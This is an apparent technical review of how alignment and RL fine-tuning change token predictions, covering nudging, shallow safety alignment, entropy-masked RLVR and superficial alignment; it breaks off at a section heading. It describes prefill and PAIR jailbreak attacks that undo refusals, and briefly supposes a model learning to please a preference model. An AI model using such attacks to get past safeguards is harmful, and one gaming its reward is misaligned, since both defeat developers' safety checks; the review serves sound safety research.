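In *NUDGING*, Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024) found that a base model's uncertainty predicts where the aligned model will disagree with it. They compared Llama-2-70B, Gemma-2-27B and OLMo-7B with their aligned versions on maths problems, knowledge questions and open-ended instructions, with 200 samples of each. They measured uncertainty by the probability of the base model's top token, which tends to fall as entropy rises. Where this probability was below 10%, the base and aligned Llama-2 models disagreed about the top token more than 90% of the time on maths problems. Over 80% of the positions where the models disagreed had a probability below 50%, although only 11% of all positions did.

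For ordinary alignment, this is the most direct support for the hypothesis that the important changes happen at a few high-entropy positions. But uncertainty predicts where shifts are possible better than where they actually occur. If 5–7% of positions shifted, as in Lin and colleagues' models, then only a third to a half of the positions below the threshold shifted.

The correlation is also partly built into the measure. When a base model's top token has less than 10% probability, at least eleven tokens share the probability, and a slight change can alter which one ranks first. Two base models that differ only in their random seeds would probably disagree there too. To separate the effect of alignment from this effect, I would want the same plot for two such base models, or a plot that uses KL divergence instead of rank.

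Fei and colleagues then tested whether changing the text at uncertain positions is enough. The large base model generates text until the probability of its top token drops below a threshold, 40% for Llama-2 and 30% for the other families. A small aligned model then supplies one word, and the base model continues. They insert whole words because the small Llama-2 model often opened with "Sure", which the base model completed to "Surely", and the answers usually got worse.

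| Average score on eleven benchmarks | Llama-2 | Gemma-2 | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large base model | 33.8 | 12.4 | 28.9 |
| Small aligned model | 42.5 | 55.7 | 31.3 |
| Large base model with nudging | 57.9 | 70.3 | 40.8 |
| Large aligned model | 56.7 | 74.4 | 39.2 |

Only about 10% of the tokens came from the small model (about 5% for Gemma-2). Because the results come from a swap test, they show which tokens can steer a base model, not which tokens the aligned model learned from. Inserting the same number of tokens at random positions would show how much choosing uncertain positions improves the results.

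There is less evidence for refusals. Fei and colleagues report that nudging makes base models safer, but they use "alignment" mainly to mean following instructions, and most of their tests are maths or knowledge questions. The threshold also misses up to a fifth of the shifted positions. At these positions, the base model gave its top token a probability of at least 50%, but the aligned model preferred a token that the base model ranked much lower. This would include cases where the base model confidently starts to comply with a harmful request.

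That may be uncommon at the first token of a reply, since a base model can continue a bare question in many ways. It is more likely when a developer adds safety training to a model that already follows instructions, because that model has learned to start by complying.

### Shallow alignment on harmful requests

The best-known comparison for safety is by Qi and colleagues, who used a jailbroken GPT-3.5-Turbo to write harmful answers to 330 harmful instructions. On these answers, the KL divergence between the aligned and base versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B was much higher over the first few tokens than over later ones, which they call shallow alignment. They define deep alignment by behaviour instead, as the model's ability to recover after a harmful start.

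These two definitions can give different results. Suppose training raises the probability of "I" as the first token from 1% to 99%, at the expense of "Sure", and raises the probability of breaking off into a refusal from 0.1% to 5% at every later position. The KL divergence is 4.5 nats at the first token but only about 0.15 at each later position, so the curve looks shallow. Yet over twenty such later positions, the chance of recovery would rise from 2% to 64%.

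A low curve therefore needs to be checked with a behavioural test. Qi and colleagues ran one by starting the aligned models' replies with the first tokens of the harmful answers. As they added more of these tokens, the attack success rate rose quickly from near zero to over 50%. In these two models, then, any changes from training at later positions were often too weak to restore the refusal.

Forcing base models to start their answers with the refusal "I apologize, but I cannot" cut harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama-2-7B and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma-7B. When the forced opening was only "I apologize", both models still gave harmful answers about 14% of the time.

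Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to the harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the aligned Gemma model began 96.7% with "I am unable". These openings could account for most of the difference in how the aligned and base models answer plain harmful requests, but that doesn't show that training worked only through them.

### Separating position from wording

Words such as "Sure" and "Here" mostly occur at the start of a reply, so a large divergence at early positions could be due to the words rather than the position. In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two. They compared Qwen3-0.6B, a small model that already follows instructions, with the same model under an added instruction to refuse, rather than comparing an aligned model with its base. The comparison used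 500 replies to harmful requests that the model had written without that instruction.

The divergence, averaged over both directions, was highest in the first ten tokens and had fallen off after the thirtieth. For each word, Fu and colleagues then subtracted the amount to be expected from its positions alone:

$$\text{excess}(v) = \frac{1}{n_v} \sum_{i:\, y_i = v} \big( D_i - \bar{D}_{t_i} \big)$$

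Here $D_i$ is the divergence at the $i$-th token of the replies, $\bar{D}_{t_i}$ is the average divergence at that token's position across all replies, and $n_v$ is the number of times word $v$ occurs. If "Sure" had a high divergence only because it tends to come first, its excess would be near zero.

The ten words with the highest divergence included "Here", "Sure" and "Certainly", and formatting such as "Title" and the asterisks that mark bold text. For these, the excess was larger than the part due to position. Fu and colleagues chose the ten for their high divergence, which also favours words with a high excess, so the comparison overstates how much wording matters in general. It is still good evidence that a rule based only on position would miss something. The formatting tokens often introduce a structured harmful answer, but a list of refusal words would not contain them.

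They also used this divergence as a training loss. The model writes its own reply, and at each token it learns to match a frozen copy of itself that is given the instruction to refuse. Tokens where the two already agree contribute little, so training concentrates on the tokens where they differ, without anyone having to select those tokens. Unlike a reward for the complete response, the frozen copy also provides a target in the middle of a harmful answer.

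Against prefill attacks, this method did better than SFT on the model's own refusals in all five models. On R1-Distill-1.5B, for example, the attack success rate was 3.6%, compared with 14.3% for SFT. Against PAIR, an attack in which another model keeps rewriting the request, this method did worse than SFT on three of the five. SFT used a fixed set of the model's replies, while this method had the model write new ones throughout training. The two methods also use different losses, so these results can't be attributed to the focus on early tokens alone.

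### Reasoning models shift throughout the response

Models that write out long reasoning before they answer show a different pattern. In *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) had a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model solve problems, mostly in mathematics, and checked how often smaller models would have chosen the same tokens. The reasoning model's disagreement with a 1.5-billion-parameter base model, and with that model's instruction-following version, first fell to about 20% and then rose to around 30%. Disagreement between the two smaller models fell and stayed low.

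The evidence suggests that training mattered more to the rebound than the difference in size, because a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters agreed closely with the large one from the start.

The disagreements clustered at the beginnings of sentences, where words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively" appear. Within a sentence, the disagreement rate dropped from about 40% to 15% over the first several tokens. When Li and colleagues let the large reasoning model write only the start of some sentences and a weaker model finish them, the pair kept 86–100% of the large model's performance on four benchmarks. A curve plotted by distance from the start of the response can hide a pattern that repeats with every sentence. *Think Outside the Policy* (2025) addresses a related problem by rescaling positions by the length of the response, since the two-hundredth token may be near the end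 of one solution and near the start of another.

Safety training can also change a model's predictions far into the response. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a reasoning model instead of a purely pretrained one and briefly trains it with SFT on about 100 prompts. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for assessing the request in its reasoning, keeping both reasoning and answer free of harmful content, making the two consistent, and offering something useful. The KL divergence from the starting model stayed high across the response on safety data but low on general data, so the change was not just a drift in the model's output overall.

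A plausible reason is that the reward depends on what the model writes throughout its reasoning. The first few tokens therefore don't determine the score, and in Young's terms, later tokens can have a nonzero average gradient. A comparison with GRPO on a single safety reward suggests that the type of reward matters. On a test that scores answers and reasoning separately, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO on that single reward got 98.8% for safe answers but only 27.3% for its reasoning. With SAVeR², the scores were 98.9% and 77.9%.

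I would still be cautious about calling this deep alignment in Qi and colleagues' sense. Training teaches the model a fixed routine of assessing, justifying and refusing, which raises the divergence at every step whether or not it makes the model harder to attack. Each point on the curve also averages only the responses long enough to reach it, so the later points may cover different requests from the earlier ones. Sun and colleagues report strong results against several jailbreaks, including 96% resistance to one that appends an optimised string to the request. A test that starts the model partway through harmful reasoning would be closer to Qi and colleagues' definition.

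### The choice of text

| Study | Models compared | Text they read | Where predictions differ most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | base and aligned | aligned model's answers to general queries | early positions; style and safety words |
| Fei and colleagues | base and aligned | aligned model's answers to maths, knowledge and open-ended questions | where the base model is uncertain |
| Qi and colleagues | base and aligned | harmful answers by another model | first few positions |
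| Fu and colleagues | one model with and without a refusal instruction | replies without the instruction | first ten positions; words that begin to comply |
| Li and colleagues | reasoning model and smaller models | reasoning model's solutions | beginnings of sentences, throughout |
| Sun and colleagues | reasoning model before and after safety training | responses to safety data | throughout |

Lin and colleagues and Qi and colleagues both found that the differences between aligned and base models shrink at later token positions, but probably for opposite reasons. In the first study, the base model is given part of an assistant's answer and continues it as the aligned model would. In the second, the aligned model is given part of a harmful answer and continues it much as the base model would. Only the second pattern is a safety problem. A developer who measured a model only on its own refusals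 could find almost no late divergence without learning what happens after a harmful opening.

The training method also matters. *The Imitation Game* (2026) applied Lin and colleagues' three classes to mathematical reasoning and found that GRPO changed the base model's predictions much less than SFT did. Most released chat models were trained in several stages, so comparing them with their base models mixes the effects of safety data with those of formatting, helpfulness and other training.

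Measuring exactly which predictions changed would still not identify the training tokens that changed them. Suppose the base model and the aligned model both give "illegal" a 60% probability at the same position in a refusal. Training on that word may have raised its probability while training on other refusals lowered it, and the comparison would show no change at that position. Both updates also changed the shared weights, which could have made "I cannot" more likely at the start of other replies. The sparse pattern that Lin and colleagues found is compatible with a training signal that came from 5% of the tokens or from nearly all of them.

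### Whether alignment is superficial

Lin and colleagues took their counts as support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment mostly teaches it which style or format to use. They also showed that, with a system prompt and three fixed examples, some base models matched or beat their aligned versions on a broad set of instructions without further training.

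Part of the disagreement over this hypothesis is about what "superficial" means. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose a definition based on information. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with weights $\theta$, they ask for the length of the shortest program that reaches the score when it can use the model:

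$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}$$

The program may contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the weights, so the definition allows several kinds of evidence to be compared on one scale. Nobody can compute the exact minimum size, but the size of any program that works is an upper limit. For some tasks, a 151-kilobyte program was enough for strong performance.

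Their results also show why critics object to the word. A model with only pretraining typically needed programs of megabytes to gigabytes to reach the best scores. After post-training, programs several orders of magnitude shorter were enough to reach the same scores. Post-training therefore added a good deal of useful information to the weights, even if pretraining had supplied the underlying abilities. The tasks were maths, translation and instruction following, so the figures don't carry over to refusals.

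In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tested safety more directly. They froze all of a base model except its output layer, which turns the final internal state into scores for the next token, and trained that layer to imitate the aligned model's predictions. They counted whatever the layer could reproduce as superficial.

| Llama-2-7B | Base | Base with new output layer | Aligned |
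|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers to harmful requests | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| Grade-school maths problems solved | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
| Truthful and informative answers | 34% | 66% | 68% |

Averaged over the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, the new layer recovered all of the improvement in safety, 78% of the improvement in truthfulness and 58% of the improvement in maths. It brought the KL divergence from the aligned model close to zero over roughly the first ten tokens, but was less successful after that. In one maths problem, the model with the new layer set out the steps correctly but then added 204, 160 and 330 to get 894 instead of 694. The most likely first digit of the total was 6 for the aligned model and 8 for the base model, a difference in a single token that has nothing to do with style.

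I think "superficial" fairly describes the change that makes these models refuse plain harmful requests. The frozen layers must already have distinguished harmful requests from others well enough for a new output layer to act on it. The change is still important, since it cut harmful answers from 66% to none. The test used no prefills or other attacks, so it shows that a shallow change can produce refusals, but not that the refusals would survive an attacker.

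The description fits maths less well, and reasoning models even less well. It is also useful for safety. When Chen and colleagues attached the learned change to a model that had lost its safety training, they recovered 88% of the alignment effect without lowering the model's score on a general knowledge test.

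## Reinforcement learning experiments on high-entropy tokens

The claim that a small minority of high-entropy tokens accounts for most of the learning in fine-tuning comes from experiments in which researchers use RLVR to train a model on competition math problems. None of these experiments rewards a model for refusing harmful requests or for being helpful. But they let researchers remove chosen tokens from training and see how much the model still learns, which is impossible when comparing two finished models.

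### Training on the top 20%

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) began *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* by measuring where a reasoning model is uncertain. They had Qwen3-8B solve problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) and computed the entropy of its next-token distribution at more than a million positions. At just over half of these positions, the entropy was below 0.01, which means the model gave at least about 99.9% of the probability to a single token. At 20% of them, the entropy was above 0.672, about the entropy of a 60–40 choice between two tokens.

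The tokens with the highest average entropy are mostly words that connect steps of reasoning, such as "wait", "however" and "thus", or introduce an assumption, such as "suppose". Those with the lowest are mostly word endings, code fragments and parts of formulas. Wang and colleagues call the high-entropy positions forking tokens. Bigelow and colleagues used the same term for positions where a different token would change the final answer. This definition is stricter, because a model can be uncertain between two words that lead to the same answer.

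To check that these positions matter, Wang and colleagues varied the temperature, a number that divides the logits before the softmax, so that higher values spread the probability more evenly across tokens. Lowering it only at the high-entropy positions reduced the AIME scores much more than lowering it only elsewhere. Raising it at the high-entropy positions gave much better results than raising it at the other positions, where a higher temperature could make the model write nonsense. Some of this difference would appear in almost any model, because where one token already has 99.9% of the probability, a lower temperature changes almost nothing, while a higher one adds a small chance of error at each of several thousand positions. The test also involves no training, so it can't show where a model learns.

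For the training experiment, they used DAPO, a version of GRPO that has no penalty for drifting from a reference model and lets probabilities rise further before it clips. In each batch, they found the entropy $\tau$ that 20% of the tokens exceeded, and gave every other token a weight of zero:

$$w_t = \mathbf{1}[H_t \geq \tau]\, A$$

Here $A$ is the usual weight derived from the reward. The experiments used three Qwen3 base models, trained on about 17,000 maths problems. In each cell below, the first number comes from training on all tokens and the second from training on only the 20% with the highest entropy.

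| Base model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average of six benchmarks | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 33.3 → 34.6 | 25.4 → 26.3 | 53.7 → 54.2 | 4,022 → 5,508 |
| Qwen3-14B | 45.2 → 50.4 | 38.1 → 42.9 | 61.4 → 64.4 | 4,752 → 7,628 |
| Qwen3-32B | 55.8 → 63.5 | 45.6 → 56.7 | 66.6 → 70.7 | 5,849 → 7,227 |

The average benefit grew with model size, from half a point to four points. The largest gain, 11 points on AIME 2025, amounts to about three more problems out of 30. The 32B model also did better on a coding test, although its training data was mostly maths. Llama-3.1-8B also scored higher with the mask, but both versions scored so low on AIME that Wang and colleagues consider this result less convincing.

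They also varied the share of high-entropy tokens used in training. For the 8B model, keeping 10%, 20% or 50% made little difference. For the larger models, 10% was slightly worse than 20%, and training on all tokens was clearly worse. The 8B model scored much lower when trained only on the 80% of tokens with the lowest entropy than in any of the other runs.

The poor result for the lowest 80% is weaker evidence than it seems that these tokens are less relevant to solving the problem, because most of them have almost no gradient. By the softmax formula, the average squared gradient length is 0.48 at a position where two tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40%, but below 0.003 at a position with an entropy of 0.01. The lowest 80% includes four times as many tokens, but the model would learn little from them even if they were just as relevant.

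The improvement in the larger models is more surprising, because the equations don't imply that removing small gradients should help. Wang and colleagues attribute it to exploration. With the 20% mask, average entropy over all tokens stayed higher during training than with 10%, 50% or 100%, so the model kept trying different lines of reasoning. Its answers also became 24–61% longer, so some of the gain may come from more reasoning per problem.

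### A random 20% and other re-runs

Comparing the top 20% of tokens by entropy with a random 20% would show how much selecting by entropy matters. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, trained Qwen3-8B on a random 20% of tokens and got an average score of 42.6, only one point below the 43.6 they got with all tokens.

Training on a random fifth of the tokens works because their gradient points, on average, in the same direction as the gradient over all the tokens. It is noisier, but a batch contains so many tokens that the noise does little harm. This resembles Kowsher and Chen's finding that models can learn from gradients at a small subset of positions. Almost any representative 20% of the tokens is therefore enough, so successful training on 20% is not by itself evidence that selecting tokens by entropy helps.

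Li and colleagues also ran a direct comparison, using more training data. Training only on tokens with high predictive entropy matched training on all tokens. It scored less than a point higher than training on a random 20% of tokens, which is within the spread between repeated runs. On AIME, training on high-entropy tokens scored lowest, at 1.8, compared with 5.8 for all tokens and 8.1 for the random 20%.

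Two other groups retested the entropy mask alongside their own methods. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) applied it to models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. *Which Tokens Matter?* (Lv, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) applied it to models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion. The table gives average scores on maths benchmarks. These are comparable only within a row because the studies used different tests. "Updates" is the number of training steps the model takes on each batch of its own answers before it writes new ones.

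| Study | Base model | All tokens | High-entropy tokens | Other subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 34.4 | 34.4 | random 20%: 33.7 |
| *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?*, 2 updates | Qwen2.5-7B | 38.7 | 35.4 | lowest 80%: 35.6 |
| The same, 16 updates | Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0 | 35.0 | lowest 80%: 30.1 |
| Lv and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 12.2 | 11.6 | |
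| The same | Qwen2.5-3B | 18.5 | 17.9 | |
| The same | Qwen2.5-7B | 29.1 | 29.9 | |

None of these runs reproduces a gain of three or four points, but they don't contradict the original result, since Wang and colleagues found almost no gain at 8 billion parameters and none of the re-runs used a larger model. The limit on answer length may matter too. Wang and colleagues allowed 20,480 tokens, and their 14B and 32B models used about 12,000 on an average AIME problem after training with the mask. The second and third studies set limits of 3,072 and 4,096 tokens, so their models could not have improved by reasoning for 12,000 tokens.

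The re-runs are evidence against the claim that low-entropy tokens contribute almost nothing. With 2 updates per batch, training on the lowest-entropy 80% of tokens improved Qwen2.5-7B's maths as much as training on the top 20% did. On questions about tables, the same model scored 67.0 with the lowest 80% and 64.3 with the top 20%. Each subset can replace much of the other, as one would expect if their gradients change the same weights in similar ways.

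### Where RLVR changes a model's predictions

Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, approached the question from the finished models. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions of it trained by RLVR, one with DAPO and one with a more tightly constrained form of GRPO called SimpleRL. Both the base model and the trained model read the trained model's AIME solutions. At each position, the researchers computed the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two predictions, a symmetric relative of KL divergence:

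$$D_{\text{JS}}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p + q)$$

The divergence runs from 0, when the predictions agree, to 0.69, when they have no token in common. It was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and at more than 98% for SimpleRL. When the researchers trained the same base model with SFT instead, many more positions changed, spread over the whole response.

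The gradient equations partly predict this difference, because confident predictions get almost no gradient from the model's own samples but can get a large one from SFT data. The pattern also depends on the settings. In a smaller model, a looser clipping limit led to changes at more positions, though the largest changes were smaller.

Under DAPO, many of the positions where predictions changed had low entropy in the base model, so training had overturned some confident predictions. Under SimpleRL, the changes were concentrated at higher entropies. The positions where predictions stayed the same mostly had low entropy, but some had high entropy. An entropy mask would therefore keep some tokens whose predictions hardly change and drop some whose predictions change a lot.

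This seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' report that RLVR mainly alters the entropy of high-entropy tokens, but they measured entropy, which can stay the same when a model's prediction changes. For example, a model that moves from 95% confidence in one word to 95% confidence in another has the same entropy as before. Wang and colleagues also found that, in a 14B model, 87% of the 20% of positions with the highest entropy were the same before and after training. The model therefore remains uncertain in mostly the same places, but it may make different choices there.

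#### Swapping tokens between the two models

Meng and colleagues then tested whether the changed positions account for the better scores. The base model writes a solution, but the trained model supplies the token wherever the two models' predictions differ by more than a threshold. After a fixed number of these interventions, the base model continues alone. In the reverse test, the models swap roles. The table gives the number of supplied tokens that differed from what the model writing the solution would have written, and their share of the response.

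| Trained model and test | Base model's score, before and after swaps | Tokens swapped in | Trained model's score, before and after swaps | Tokens swapped in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL, AIME 2024 | 8.2 → above 25 | 38 (3.9%) | 25.5 → below 8.3 | 29 (5.0%) |
| SimpleRL, AIME 2025 | 5.3 → above 14 | 13 (1.5%) | 12.7 → below 4 | 31 (4.7%) |
| DAPO, AIME 2024 | 8.2 → above 44 | 280 (7.8%) | 44.8 → below 8.5 | 173 (10.1%) |
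| DAPO, AIME 2025 | 5.0 → above 33 | 230 (6.5%) | 32.0 → below 4.5 | 181 (9.9%) |

The scores rose or fell gradually as the number of interventions grew, and no single token was decisive. A human reader would often have considered the substituted words interchangeable with the originals, but enough substitutions together undid the training.

Like nudging, this is a swap test. It shows that most of RLVR's effect on the model's behaviour occurs at a few positions, but not which training tokens caused that effect. The trained model also has to process the whole solution to determine where to intervene, so the base model gets help at the positions where the two models' predictions differ.

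In a small training experiment, Meng and colleagues gave more weight to tokens whose predictions had changed most since the previous version of the model. This raised the average score over three benchmarks from 42.5 to 45.1. In a separate run, they gave more weight to the tokens whose predictions had changed least, and the average rose from the same baseline to 44.9. These similar gains are hard to reconcile with the idea that the learning signal is only in tokens whose predictions are changing.

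#### The direction of the changes

At the positions that changed, training mostly promoted tokens that were already likely under the base model. The trained model's top token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and more than 90% for SimpleRL. Only about 5% of DAPO's top tokens at these positions had a probability below 1% in the base model, and almost none of SimpleRL's did. Meng and colleagues describe this as selection rather than invention, but add that the rare promotions of unlikely tokens may matter disproportionately.

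*What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* split the gradient into the part from answers that scored above their group's average and the part from those that scored below. Both parts were similar in magnitude to the full gradient, but the leading directions of the below-average part were on average 28° from those of the full gradient, compared with 40.5° for the above-average part. The paper concludes that learning depends more on correcting errors than on reinforcing success. A successful sample raises the probability of one token at the expense of the others, while a failed sample lowers the probability of a token and shifts it mostly to alternatives that were already likely.

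### Rare tokens and the size of the gradient

A second group of studies selects tokens by the probability the model gave them when it sampled them. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* trained models on puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. In one experiment, it updated a 7B model only on tokens with a probability below 25%. Probabilities across the vocabulary changed in much the same pattern as when the model trained on all tokens. The probabilities of tokens above 75% changed more in this run, which excluded those tokens from the loss, than in a run that trained only on them.

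This directly shows that token positions share the model's parameters. The sharing also caused errors. After a normal update, slightly fewer than half of the high-probability tokens in above-average answers had become more likely, although the update gave all of them positive weights. For the rest, the gradients of low-probability tokens had overridden their own.

The paper proposes two ways to reduce the influence of low-probability tokens. One multiplies each token's weight by $\alpha p + 1 - \alpha$, where $p$ is its probability. With $\alpha = 0.3$, a token with a probability of 1% keeps about 70% of its weight and one with 99% keeps nearly all of it. The other method trains on low-probability tokens first and high-probability tokens second, so that the second step can correct harmful changes made by the first. Together, the methods improved a 3B model's puzzle score by 46% relative to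 GRPO, but on maths each added only about one point. Leaving out the high-probability tokens made the puzzle results much worse.

This seems to be the opposite of Wang and colleagues' advice, because high-entropy positions tend to produce low-probability tokens, but the two groups of tokens are not the same. A model that is 98% certain of the next token will occasionally sample a different one, which gives a low-probability token at a low-entropy position.

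In *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) found two kinds of low-probability words in maths solutions. Some, such as "wait" and "however", also appear among Wang and colleagues' high-entropy words and can start a new line of reasoning. Others, such as "cost" and "fine", are irrelevant to the solution. Ordinary GRPO gradually eliminated the low-probability uses of the first kind. Adding a reward for high entropy made the second kind more common, and training collapsed sooner.

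Huang and colleagues therefore protect only some rare tokens. They discard tokens whose probability is less than 2% of the top token's, on the grounds that useful rare tokens are on average more likely than irrelevant ones. When training on a failed answer would lower the probability of one of the remaining rare tokens, a penalty limits the drop. With this method, a 14B model averaged 60.2% on five maths benchmarks, 2.7 points above earlier methods.

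#### How a part of the gradient can be larger than the whole

*What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* measured the gradients of different groups of tokens in a 7B model. The gradient from tokens with a probability below 20% had a norm equal to 409% of the full gradient's. The figure was 340% for high-entropy tokens and 50% for tokens with a probability above 80%.

Gradients are vectors and can cancel, so these percentages are not shares of a total. Suppose the rare tokens together push a parameter up by 4.09 units and all the other tokens push it down by 3.09. The rare tokens' part is then 409% of the full gradient, which is 1 unit up. Similarly, "I" and "cannot" in the first three words of a refusal could each have a large gradient that the rest of the batch mostly cancels.

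Averaging can have the same effect without any cancellation. If each group's gradient is an average over its tokens, a small group with large gradients will have a larger average gradient than the full set of tokens. Suppose 5% of tokens are rare, and their average gradient is 4.09 times as long as the overall average and points the same way. They would then contribute only about 20% of the total. The 409% figure is compatible with either explanation, so it shows that rare tokens have strong gradients, but not that they determine most of the update.

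The paper also reports that the gradient from rare tokens is well aligned with the full gradient, at an average angle of 27.8°, compared with 44.2° for high-entropy tokens. These angles compare the main directions along which each layer's gradient varies, and reversing one of the gradients would not change them. A small angle means that two groups of tokens act on the same features of the model, though possibly in opposite directions.

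#### Why clipping changes which tokens dominate

The paper attributes the conflicting advice to clipping. GRPO usually takes several training steps on each batch of answers, and it clips tokens based on the ratio of their new probability to their old one. If a token in a successful answer goes from 2% to 3%, the ratio is 1.5, which is above the usual limit of 1.2, so the token stops contributing to the gradient. A token that starts at 90% can reach a ratio of at most 1.11, so the upper limit never affects it.

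Clipping removes more low-probability tokens from the update as the model takes more steps on each batch. With 16 steps, DAPO clipped 35–50% of tokens with probabilities below 0.4 but only 5–15% of those above 0.8. Wang and colleagues took 16 steps per batch, while the knights and knaves experiments used 2. Clipping had already removed many low-probability tokens in Wang and colleagues' experiments, especially at low-entropy positions, but in the knights and knaves experiments those tokens remained and dominated the update.

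The maths scores fit this account. Training on the 80% of tokens with the lowest entropy matched training on the top 20% with 2 steps, but scored five points lower with 16. On a number puzzle, however, the lowest 80% scored nine points lower than the top 20% with 2 steps and slightly higher with 16. Clipping probably explains some of the disagreement between studies, but the task evidently matters too.

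### Two more ways to choose tokens

Lv and colleagues combine entropy and probability in one number, the Relative Surprisal Index:

$$\text{RSI}_t = 1 - \frac{-\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{H_t}$$

The fraction is the surprisal of the sampled token divided by the entropy, which is the expected surprisal at that position. A token as surprising as expected has an index of 0, a fully predictable token has an index close to 1, and a token much more surprising than expected has a large negative index. Lv and colleagues train only on tokens with an index between −6 and an upper limit of 0.8 to 0.95. This removes the predictable majority and the rare tokens at positions where the model was confident.

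The method improved on GRPO by 2.1, 3.3 and 2.2 points for models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and did better than both the entropy mask and the adjustment for rare tokens. However, Lv and colleagues chose the upper limit separately for each model size, taking the best of three values on the same benchmarks. With the other two values, the gains were only 0.1 to 1.1 points. They used a single random seed, so gains that small may be noise.

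Li and colleagues look instead at the model's attention to earlier tokens. If $a_{t,j}$ is the share of attention that position $t$ gives to position $j$, and $N_t$ is the number of positions available, the attention entropy is

$$H_t^{\text{att}} = -\frac{1}{\log N_t} \sum_j a_{t,j} \log a_{t,j}$$

Attention entropy is low when the model relies on a few earlier tokens and high when it draws on many. It correlates only weakly (−0.19) with ordinary entropy, which measures uncertainty about the next token. Training on the 20% of tokens with the lowest attention entropy was stable but scored 2.7 points lower on average than training on all tokens. When training used the highest 20%, five of eight runs collapsed. The other three scored 12.3 on AIME, compared with 5.8 for training on all tokens, but this comparison leaves out the collapsed runs.

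Keeping all the tokens and changing their weights worked better. Li and colleagues gave more weight to tokens with low attention entropy early in training and to those with high attention entropy later, which raised the average from 34.4 to 37.2. They chose this order to make the model stable before emphasising the more volatile tokens. The evidence for that explanation is mixed, because the reverse order did much worse on AIME but gave nearly the same average, 36.9.

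Selecting tokens by entropy, probability, the ratio of the two, or attention gives substantially different sets, and each criterion has improved on training on all tokens in at least one study. It is therefore unlikely that any one of them identifies the tokens that carry the learning signal. Some of the gains may come from effects that many masks and weightings share, such as less noise, higher entropy during training, or a different balance between successful and failed answers.

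### From maths to harmlessness and helpfulness

The masking experiments show that RLVR can teach mathematical reasoning from a fifth of the tokens, and that in models with 14 billion parameters or more, training on a high-entropy fifth can work better than training on all tokens. They don't show that high-entropy tokens are necessary or uniquely informative, because the random control was run only on an 8B model, where selecting tokens by entropy brought no clear advantage.

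There are reasons to expect a different result for refusals. A maths solution contains hundreds of uncertain positions, and the model can often recover from a bad choice at one of them, whereas a refusal mostly depends on its first few words. If a model chooses between only two openings, "I cannot" and "Sure", the entropy is above 0.672 only while the probability of refusing is between about 40% and 60%. Under a mask with that threshold, a model that complies 98% of the time would not train on this choice. A model that was learning to refuse would stop training on it once the probability of refusing reached about 60%, unless the losses on other tokens raised that probability further.

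The threshold depends on the batch and might be higher for ordinary conversation, where many wordings are acceptable. A choice between two tokens has an entropy of at most 0.693 nats. If a fifth of the tokens in a batch exceeded that, the mask would drop a choice between two openings even if both were equally likely, and keep many positions where the choice of adjective hardly affects the reward.

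The first refusals are the most valuable samples for a model that usually complies, and several of these methods would discard them. With a 2% chance of refusing, a group of eight answers contains at least one refusal about 15% of the time. If the reward favours refusing, the first token of a lone refusal has a large positive weight and a gradient near the maximum. But the entropy at its position is only 0.1, so an entropy mask would remove it, and its RSI is about −39, far below Lv and colleagues' lower limit of −6. Reducing the weight of rare tokens would weaken the token's update, and Huang and colleagues' protection would not help, because it covers only failed answers. Filtering out such tokens may remove noise in maths, but in safety training it could remove the behaviour the developer wants.

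Exploration is also less desirable in a finished safety-trained model. Wang and colleagues found that DAPO tended to raise the entropy of positions that were already uncertain, which helps a model that needs to try several approaches to a problem. But if a model complies with a harmful request in 1% of its answers, someone who asks a hundred times has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. A developer would therefore want the entropy to fall close to zero where the model decides to refuse.

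Training for helpfulness is probably more like training on maths when a task has a checkable result, such as working code. For open-ended advice, the score usually comes from a model of human preferences, and tone, length or formatting can affect it at any point in the answer. The model might then learn to produce what the preference model scores highly at the positions where it is uncertain. A test of the entropy mask would need to compare it with a random mask of the same size under such a reward. For harmlessness, the test would also need prompts that start the model partway through a harmful answer.

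## Supervised fine-tuning on selected tokens

Unlike RLVR, SFT usually trains on text the model didn't write, and it raises the probability of every token in that text, including typos, filler and arbitrary wording. A loss mask can therefore concentrate training on informative tokens and also stop the model from learning things that nobody meant to teach it.

### Excess loss

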